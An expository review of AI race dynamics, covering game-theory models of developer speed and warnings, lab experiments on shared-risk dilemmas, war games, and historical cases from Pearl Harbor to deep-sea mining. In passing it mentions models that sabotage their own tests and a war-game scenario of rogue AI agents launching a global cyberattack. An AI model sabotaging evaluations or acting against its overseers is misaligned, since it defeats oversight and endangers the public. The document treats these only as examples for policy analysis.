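A developer may race because it bears only part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all three hope to earn.

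Arriving early makes a developer more likely, but not certain, to win a commercial prize. If three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance. If one is a year ahead of the other two, which are level with each other, its chance rises to 55%.

Gan then asks how much safer another month of delay must make the world before a developer accepts it. He measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. (A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) If one rule sets the same pace for all three developers and aims only at their joint profit, another month is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A developer that chooses for itself requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Discounting again accounts for 0.0025 of this, another 0.005 arises because the developer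 counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest.

In the baseline, racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months. Under the common rule they would take 69 months. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for different amounts of safety research.

| Computing power spent on safety | Racing | Separate choices, no contest | Common rule |
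|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 75.0% | 11.8% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

These figures are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Gan took the 75%, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is not a result of the model. The comparison between columns is more informative. If every developer has to spend 25% on safety, the race becomes less dangerous, but the developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. A common rule with the same safety share lowers the risk to 4.1%.

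For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary accord of 29 September to have no effect on speed. It provides for controls and audits but leaves each developer free to choose its pace. A single developer also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound all three.

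The contest seems to explain most of the danger, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each developer count all the hazard it creates closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% in a second version where racing carries a 25% risk.

The strength of the contest is partly an assumption. Gan chose the value that makes developers spend 50% on capability research, rather than a measured one. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value produces that 50%. He notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher, but anyone who thinks the full-speed risk is that low has little reason to rely on this calibration.

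Publishing capability findings could remove the incentive to race without a common rule. If every developer published at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, developers publish late and leave some research out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model ignores.

### Why a rival's warning may not convince

In these models, every firm knows how dangerous development is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, drops this assumption. In its model, two developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Such evidence looks manipulative in a race, because a developer gains by frightening its rival into slowing down.

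A hypothetical example shows how much this suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose developer B thinks there is a 10% chance that a new training method makes models sabotage their tests, and developer A then warns B that it does. If the danger is real, A would send this warning 90% of the time. If it isn't, an honest A would still send it by mistake 5% of the time. B should then raise its estimate to 67%. But if B thinks A would send the warning 50% of the time even without any danger, B should raise its estimate only to 17%.

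A may try to be more persuasive by showing B only the ten worst of 1,000 test runs. According to the ICML paper, selective disclosure to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. B doesn't know what the other 990 runs looked like and may reasonably suspect A of bad motives.

B's ability to check the claim matters more. Suppose B can run a test that confirms every real danger and exposes nine out of ten false alarms. If A's warning passes the test, B should again put the chance of danger at 67%, even if it still thinks A exaggerates half the time. In the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. This suggests that a developer with a similar model and similar tests is the easiest to convince. A distant competitor, or a government without its own evaluators, would have to take much more on trust.

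Developers may believe a warning and still not act on it if their threshold for action is too high. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two developers 100, and a safety project would prevent it. The project costs each developer 20 if both undertake it, but 60 for a developer acting alone, which would lose its place in the race. Each would therefore act once the risk reached 20% if it expected the other to join in, but only at 60% if it didn't. If a warning convinces both that the risk is 40%, but each expects the other to carry on, neither will act. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for a lag between a system's state and the forces acting on it.

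### What a warning would have to change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a warning helps if it makes teams less hostile to each other's success, or steers them towards methods in which success depends more on skill than on recklessness. In the two-team example, telling each team how close its rival is would raise the risk.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the effect of a warning depends on the firms' initial estimate of the hazard. With the cutoffs at 0.2 and 0.5, a warning that raises both firms' estimate from 0.05 to 0.15 changes nothing. One that raises it from 0.15 to 0.25 makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because racing remains an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, more evidence of danger may do less to slow a firm than a reason to expect its rival to slow down. A public warning could supply that reason if each firm sees the other accept it, while separate private briefings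 might not.

In Gan's model, a warning can slow developers just by making them more afraid. If all three developers came to believe that the cumulative hazard was twice as high at every speed, each month of delay would be worth twice as much to them. By his formulas, they would cut their research share from 50% to less than 10%. Halving the strength of the contest would have about the same effect. But the warning has to convince all three, because restraint by one developer achieves little.

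*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result about "warning shots", limited disasters that reveal a greater danger. In its model, the loser of the race gets almost nothing, so a warning shot has little effect on the pressure to deploy first and can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. It then believes that deploying first would lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. The worse the disaster would be, the more that reduction matters, and the more urgent winning seems. A warning shot slows this race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the damage or by making the winner share its gains.

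A warning can slow the race or speed it up, depending on what the developer thinks will happen if it waits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, waiting can lead to a safe and profitable future shared with the rival, while in *Strategic Preemption*, the rival then deploys a system at least as dangerous as the developer's own.

The models also differ on whether a voluntary pledge can hold. In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so nobody can punish a developer that breaks its word, and the pledge fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach, so a pledge can hold if they discover the breach soon enough. Real developers can change their plans within weeks, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, but they often cannot see what their rivals are training, so they may not discover a breach in time.

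*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and Gan's model also assume that all developers agree on the hazard. If one developer in the worked example estimates it at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, the one with the lower estimate will race and the other will probably follow, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Both models count only the developers' own losses, so a developer that also cared about harm to the public would slow down sooner. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need the newest models for their work, slowing capabilities would also slow safety, and pacing would help less than the model implies.

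## Laboratory experiments and war games on warnings of shared disaster

Game theorists assume that players calculate well and expect others to do the same. Experimental economists have tested a similar problem on real people, mostly students, in games where everyone loses money unless the group makes enough sacrifices. Most of this research is about climate change, but an AI slowdown has much the same structure. Each developer gives something up by holding back, all developers benefit from that restraint, and too little of it may end in disaster for everyone.

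### A joint target and a stated risk

Many later experiments reuse a game from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, which they know from the start. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. That paper repeated the 90% game and added versions with unequal starting sums.

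Failure is easy to understand at the lower risks, because the group gains nothing on average by reaching the target. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10% risk and €20 at a 50% risk. At a 90% risk the average falls to €4, so the groups that failed lost most of what they could have kept, even though they knew the exact risk and had no reason to doubt it.

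The players in that game could not announce their plans. Dannenberg and colleagues later added proposals and pledges, and every group that knew the €120 threshold then avoided the loss. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated this version in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, and 90% of groups avoided the loss. Communication was not the only change, because groups that fell short in these two experiments were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, while those in the earlier game had a 90% chance of losing all of it. But *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, an experiment with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, also reports that even very limited communication overcame inaction.

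### How precise a warning must be

A warning can be vague about how bad a disaster would be or about how close it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of vagueness separately on 400 students in Magdeburg, without mentioning climate change. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

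| Loss per student | Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Between €10 and €20 | 150 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| €15 | Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between €10 and €20 | Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. This is because an uncertain threshold makes one more chip worth less to its buyer than it costs. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members buy 15 each, a student who also buys 15 pays €6 and avoids a loss of €15. With one chip fewer, the whole group fails. But if the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, and the chip costs €1. The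 ten members together gain €2 from the chip, so buying it would benefit the group, but no member gains enough to want to pay for it.

The students who did not know the threshold also proposed a higher target, 166 chips on average compared with 152 among those who knew both the threshold and the loss, but then bought about half as many. Depending on the condition, 75% or 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who knew the threshold. In a questionnaire, students said they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. An executive who calls for an industry-wide slowdown while nobody knows where the danger begins could have the same motive, so such calls are a poor guide to what the company will do.

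Two of the groups that knew the threshold and the loss failed, each because one of its ten students bought far fewer chips than promised. The unilateralist's curse poses the same danger to a joint pause, which one developer could break.

In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow the range has to be. If it is w chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. A €1 chip is then worth buying for a student who loses €15 in a disaster if

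15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

or if w is at most 15.8. Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 10 chips but not one of 20.

The paper reports on 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 98% when they knew the threshold to 80% with a range of 10 chips, 55% with 20, 46% with 30 and 18% with 100. (The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups.)

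The limit of 15.8 chips is specific to this game. If the loss were €150 and nothing else changed, the limit would be 158 chips, and players could still cooperate even with the range of 100 to 200. A warning that convinces developers they have far more to lose might therefore work without giving a precise threshold, though neither experiment tested losses that large. As in the game models, only the player's own loss counts.

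By this logic, an evaluator who can show that the next model is dangerous should have more influence than a scientist who argues that some later model will be. The vaguer warning may still help, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none.

### A warning that arrives halfway

Companies usually receive warnings after they have started work, and perhaps after they have stopped trusting each other. Hurlstone and colleagues reproduced this situation with 240 people from the University of Western Australia in 40 groups of six. As in the 2008 game, each player had $40 and paid in up to $4 in each of ten rounds. A group whose total fell short of a threshold lost 90% of what its members had left. In three of the four conditions, players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0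 and $240. Before round 6, players in two of these conditions received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| Condition | Threshold in rounds 6 to 10 | Average paid by a group | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from the start | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| No warning | $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| Wide warning | $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

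The wide warning had no measurable benefit. Groups that received it paid slightly more than groups without a warning, but the new range also ruled out the low thresholds that a group could have met by luck. After the narrow warning, groups paid significantly more in the second half of the game and caught up with those that had known the threshold from the start. Their chance of avoiding the loss was higher, at 61% compared with 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

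Even the groups with the narrow warning mostly stopped near the middle of the range. Paying $132, or $22 per player instead of $20, would have made them entirely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid that much. If developers behave similarly, a warning might persuade them to accept a delay that will probably be long enough, but not a slightly longer one that removes the remaining risk.

This test favored the warning, even with no enforcement behind it, because the warning was true, reached everyone at once, and came from experimenters who had no stake in the result. A developer warned by a rival has good reason to suspect exaggeration, as in the formal early-warning model. But the players had only small sums to lose, and people may take a warning more seriously when their company or their life is at stake.

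### Moving first towards restraint

A developer that slows down before its rivals hopes they will follow. These experiments provide little evidence on whether they would, because players made their pledges at the same time and could break them. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a closer test by Tavoni and colleagues, in which players knew the threshold. For the first three rounds, the software made three players in each group pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. Once everyone could choose freely, the players who had paid nothing still paid much less than the others, even though they were now richer.

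In another condition, players could announce in rounds 4 and 7 how much they intended to pay by the end. Far more groups avoided disaster, because the rich players signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor ones believed them. These announcements were not binding, and they may have worked only because everyone knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also kept their word when they knew the threshold.

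An interim target had a smaller effect. In a later experiment by Milinski and others, which Hurlstone and colleagues also summarise, groups had to reach a first threshold by the middle of the game. Payments rose towards that point, dropped sharply and then rose again. Slightly more groups reached the final target. Developers might similarly try harder before a review date and ease off after it.

### An AI race in the laboratory

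Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, simulated an AI race in an online experiment that 340 participants completed. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

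A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability rose with how often it had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if it had always done so. The instructions stated this maximum, which was the closest thing to a warning in the experiment.

Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%, and no less often than when it was 60%. The regressions and effect sizes show that they chose it somewhat more often when the maximum was only 10%, though one figure caption gives the opposite direction. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

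A player who chose Unsafe was not necessarily ignoring a 90% risk, because the risk depended on how often they chose it. In a nine-round race, choosing Unsafe once carried a risk of 10% under the harshest rule and 6.7% under the middle one. If the rival always played Safe, that one choice was enough to win the whole prize, so the player could expect to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 if both stayed Safe. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only 7 units when the maximum risk was 90%. Each player therefore had a reason to choose Unsafe occasionally, even though both would earn far less if neither showed any restraint.

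The rival's behaviour seems to have mattered more than the stated risk. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The regression the researchers planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gives a ratio of only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Both results are correlations, and the researchers caution against reading them as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

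The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both companies had played Safe in the previous round, but this result is significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. By contrast, among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment only partly supports the loss-framing prediction that a company that is behind will gamble.

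In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, each company's setback harmed only itself, and no outsider warned anyone during the race. An experiment closer to the case of AI developers would add a loss shared by all the companies and a warning halfway through like the one in the Australian study.

People may also race harder against some rivals than others. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back against one* (2026) reports on an auction in which 1,395 participants in the United Kingdom escalated against a rival labelled human and held back against one labelled an optimising machine. The auction was not about AI development, but if some of the escalation comes from personal rivalry, evidence of a shared danger would do little to reduce that part.

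### What war games add

In a war game, the organisers give players roles and a crisis and observe their decisions. The players often know far more about government or AI than students do, but they have no money at stake, and the games seldom have a comparison group.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest recent programme. Over about a year, it ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Sessions last two hours, so about 13 people took part in each. Players face an acute crisis for American national or economic security, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means and how to respond (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

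RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times. In it, rogue AI agents have launched a global cyberattack, and players recommend a response to the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the "Viral Uplift" scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran it ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists (*Infinite Potential*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila and RAND's European branch ran similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

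These exercises cannot show how often a company pauses after a warning, because the players take government roles and the crisis has already begun. Players who recommend shutting down AI systems after a cyberattack are responding to harm, and might not have acted on a warning beforehand. The exercises are more useful for judging whether a government would act against developers, and therefore whether its warnings are credible. But someone playing a minister in a two-hour game faces no lobbyists, courts or voters, and may order a shutdown more readily than a real minister would.

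Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, is more relevant to the question. It simulates a race among the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In such a game, a warning can reach a company while it can still decide whether to go ahead, and the players' arguments can show which reasons for going ahead they find convincing. For example, they might dismiss a scientist's report but stop once a rival agrees to inspections.

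A count of such decisions would be hard to apply to real companies, since the organisers decide how dangerous the technology is and how quickly players find out. If every player who ignores a warning soon causes an accident, the others will learn to be careful. The organisers could measure the effect of a warning better if they repeated the same scenario and included the warning in a random half of the games, but they would need a lot of games. If players paused in seven of ten games with a warning and three of ten without one, the difference would not be statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues got the same numbers, and no significant difference, when they compared groups with and without the narrow warning at a threshold of $120.

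## Historical cases: who heeded outside warnings and who moved first

The actors in historical cases had far more at stake than the few euros in a laboratory experiment, but historians have to work out from documents what each actor had heard and stood to lose, which an experimenter would already know. The seven cases here involve three states, three groups or individuals in science, and a mining company. For each, we need to know what waiting meant to the actor, who warned it, whether whoever gave the warning could penalize it, and what the actor did next.

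### Japan, Egypt and South Korea

In 1941 Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the oil. Japan's navy had enough for perhaps two years, or less in a war. Its chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told colleagues in early September that Japan was getting weaker while its enemies were getting stronger. If Japan waited, it would either lose the ability to fight or have to accept American terms, which included leaving China.

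The warnings were forceful. Roosevelt told Japan's ambassador in August that the United States would respond to further expansion, and he had kept the Pacific fleet at Hawaii since 1940. Japan's leaders did not expect an easy victory. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. Japan attacked in December anyway. A few weeks earlier, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, had drafted a three-month truce that would have allowed Japan some oil, but he dropped it. Japan might have refused the truce, but it would have made waiting more bearable, which another threat could not do.

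President Anwar Sadat found the status quo intolerable in 1973, even though Egypt was not running out of anything vital. Israel had occupied Sinai since 1967, the Suez Canal was closed, and students had protested against his failure to act. Israel had bombed targets deep inside Egypt in 1970, and it partly mobilised in May 1973. Sadat's generals took this threat seriously and planned a war that would limit their losses. The army would cross the canal and hold a narrow strip under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, without trying to reconquer Sinai.

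The crossing on 6 October succeeded. Egypt's forces later advanced beyond their missile cover and suffered heavy losses, and Israel surrounded one of their armies. But the war revived diplomacy, and by 1982 Egypt had regained Sinai through a peace treaty. Theories of why deterrence fails emphasise leaders who ignore the threatened penalty or accept it. Egypt's leaders also looked for a way to attack that would bring a smaller penalty.

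South Korea is the clearest success among the three states. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons effort in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. In 1975 his government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials wanted the purchase cancelled. They could hold up loans for a nuclear power station, and they told Seoul that the whole security relationship was at risk. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also pressed it to cancel. In January 1976 South Korea gave up the French plant.

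This case meets most of the test for restraint. The warning came first, the plan was well advanced, and Park gave up a route to a weapon he thought he needed. The change was less durable, because some research continued and Park's interest revived after President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops. South Korea could do without a bomb as long as those troops stayed, and it might lose them if it built one. The ally that threatened South Korea therefore also made it tolerable to wait, whereas nobody offered Japan a comparable guarantee in 1941.

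### Scientists without a regulator

In early 1939 physicists had just learnt that uranium atoms can split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also looking for these neutrons, and raised the idea of not publishing such results. The team published its first finding in March. At the end of the month Szilard's circle cabled a firmer proposal that everyone withhold their papers. The French team replied that this was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard of similar work.

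On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, which was somewhat too high. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about the possible uses of a chain reaction. By then, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had also published the papers they had been holding back. The episode illustrates the unilateralist's curse, because one team's refusal to withhold its results ended everyone's restraint.

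Szilard could not punish anyone for publishing. He was also doing the same experiments, so his appeal looked much like a rival's request for more time. Joliot-Curie and his wife Irène had narrowly missed discovering the neutron a few years before, and if he waited, he risked losing credit for another discovery.

Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss the risks. Nobody is known to have broken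 this moratorium before the meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules.

The letter had no legal force, but several things made it easier to obey than Szilard's appeal. Its signatories included some of the field's leading researchers, and they gave up the same experiments themselves. The wait was short, and because it applied to everyone, laboratories that complied did not expect to fall behind their rivals. Many American laboratories also depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which the letter asked to set up a committee on the risks, so a scientist who ignored the letter might reasonably have worried about the next grant.

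He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had a much vaguer warning. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The statement set no date for a decision and no penalty. In 2017 an American academies' report, which He later cited in support of his work, said that trials might be permissible in future under strict conditions. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

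Scientists had also warned He Jiankui personally. Several Americans knew something of his plans, and some told him not to go ahead, but none exposed him publicly in time. He could therefore expect fame if he was first and had little reason to fear being stopped. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did, but there was little to enforce them. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. His sentence may deter other scientists, but it came only after the experiment.

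### Deep-sea mining before the rules are ready

Unlike these actors, The Metals Company is a business whose regulator has not finished writing the rules. The Canadian firm wants to collect polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, from the floor of the Pacific. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls access to them. The Authority has 172 member states, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), but the United States is not one of them. The Authority has issued rules for exploration and is still negotiating those for commercial mining, known as the mining code.

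The company has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the Authority. Nauru sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the treaty rules to give the Authority two years to finish the code. The Authority missed that deadline in 2023 and then aimed for 2025.

Waiting is expensive for The Metals Company, which has no income from mining. At the end of September 2026 it had about $123 million in cash and available credit, and its operations had used $19.4 million in three months, according to its *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). At that rate the money would last about 19 months. Other holders of exploration contracts face the same delay, and many have spent less than planned in response. Some, such as Germany's geological institute, are state bodies that can afford to wait much longer.

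On 27 March 2025 The Metals Company turned to another regulator, announcing that an American subsidiary would apply for permits under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The next day the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, told member states in *Announcement by The Metals Company* (2025) that any unilateral action "would constitute a violation of international law". In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits, and the company applied five days later. Carvalho's *Statement on the US Executive Order* (2025) followed within a day.

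Carvalho could not withhold an American permit, but she also warned that the minerals could be hard to sell, as Infomarine reported in *ISA chief warns that unlicensed deep sea mining ores will be hard to sell*. This threat was more practical because treaty members must not recognise mineral rights acquired outside the treaty's system, and the company needs partners in member countries. It plans to use a ship from Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor, and may process its first nodules at a plant in Japan. If either government stopped these firms from taking part, an American permit would be worth much less.

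The warnings did not make The Metals Company scale back its plans. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The company applied the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Its subsidiaries' contracts from the Authority cover parts of this area. Three other companies have followed it by applying to explore the region under American law.

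#### What the Authority did

The Authority can penalise the subsidiaries because they want to keep their contracts. In July 2025 its Council of 36 member states ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) attributes the inquiry largely to The Metals Company's two subsidiaries. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches. All replied that they had none to report, and two called the request unlawful.

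The subsidiaries then took the Authority to court. In May they asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international tribunal for the law of the sea, to suspend the inquiry. This was the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the judges ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain the inquiry to the companies, but did not decide who was right.

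Both sides claimed support from the orders. The Metals Company emphasised in *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) that the judges saw a real and imminent risk to the subsidiaries' rights. Greenpeace International (2026) replied that the chamber had not found any violation of those rights. The Authority said that the inquiry remained in effect after the orders, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders* (2026).

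Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract, for five years according to PINA (2026), a Pacific news service. France, Germany and others insisted that the extension should not affect the outcome of the inquiry, and Brazil said it implied nothing about whether the company had complied. Greenpeace had warned that imposing no consequences could look like permission to mine unilaterally.

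The Council had a legal reason to extend the contract. Its expert commission had found that NORI met the criteria, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), and the judges had just told the Authority to respect due process. But the extension clearly weakened deterrence, because the company kept its place in the international system while it pursued a permit outside it. A penalty is also unlikely soon, because the Council gave its commission until the end of its mid-2027 meetings to provide the companies with the information they were owed.

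Other states objected to unilateral mining but did not agree on a response. By the end of July, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause. China, Russia and the African Group were among those concerned that applications outside the treaty covered about 80,000 square kilometres set aside for the Authority's own mining arm, which is meant to help developing countries take part. Members could not agree to ask the tribunal for an opinion on the legal consequences, and the session ended without a mining code. According to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026), members did grant mining companies provisional observer status, a decision that the conservation group WWF criticised.

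#### What the American regulator did

The United States told the July meeting that it had not yet approved any application, but NOAA had already taken several steps towards approval. In April it found that the main application complied fully with its information requirements. In May it certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, as Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports. Despite that headline, certification only means that the applicant qualifies, and NOAA must still complete an environmental review before it can issue a licence. Two conservation groups sued over the certification in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public should have seen, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration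 Permit* (2026).

NOAA had expected to decide by the end of October whether to certify the main application. On 3 November it told the company it now expected to decide by mid-December, because it needed time to review more than 1,600 public comments. In the spring the company expected the whole process to finish by March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* (2026). The company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, now says it could have the permit by about November 2027.

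As of early December 2026, the company has no permit and has not begun commercial mining, but this is poor evidence that the warnings restrained it. The known causes of the delay are American procedures. The company's production system will not be ready until the last quarter of 2027, so waiting a few months for the permit may do it little harm. The public comments were outside warnings of a kind, and they had some effect because the law required NOAA to read them.

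As in Egypt's case, the company took the risk of a penalty seriously enough to look for a way to reduce it, and a government that wanted the minerals for its own reasons provided one. A frontier developer might similarly move work to a country with weaker rules. But it could release a finished model within hours, whereas a mining company needs a ship, a processing plant and years of preparation, which give its opponents time to act and several firms to put pressure on.

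### When a disaster leads to an agreement

Some people who work on AI policy expect governments to agree on rules only after a serious accident. The Option Space, a publication on AI geopolitics, tested this idea by comparing whether past "warning shots" led to international agreements. Its cases include two nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer and several epidemics.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not lead to a binding international agreement. About 140,000 people left their homes, and the United States reformed its nuclear regulator, but almost no radiation escaped and other countries treated the accident as an American problem. In April 1986, Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, states had negotiated two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. They negotiated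 through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already existed, had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and counted the Soviet Union among its members.

The ozone agreement took much longer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and industry fought regulation for about a decade. The discovery of the hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the problem urgent, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Option Space says that a UN body had already done preparatory work, and that the chemical company DuPont had switched from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had found profitable substitutes.

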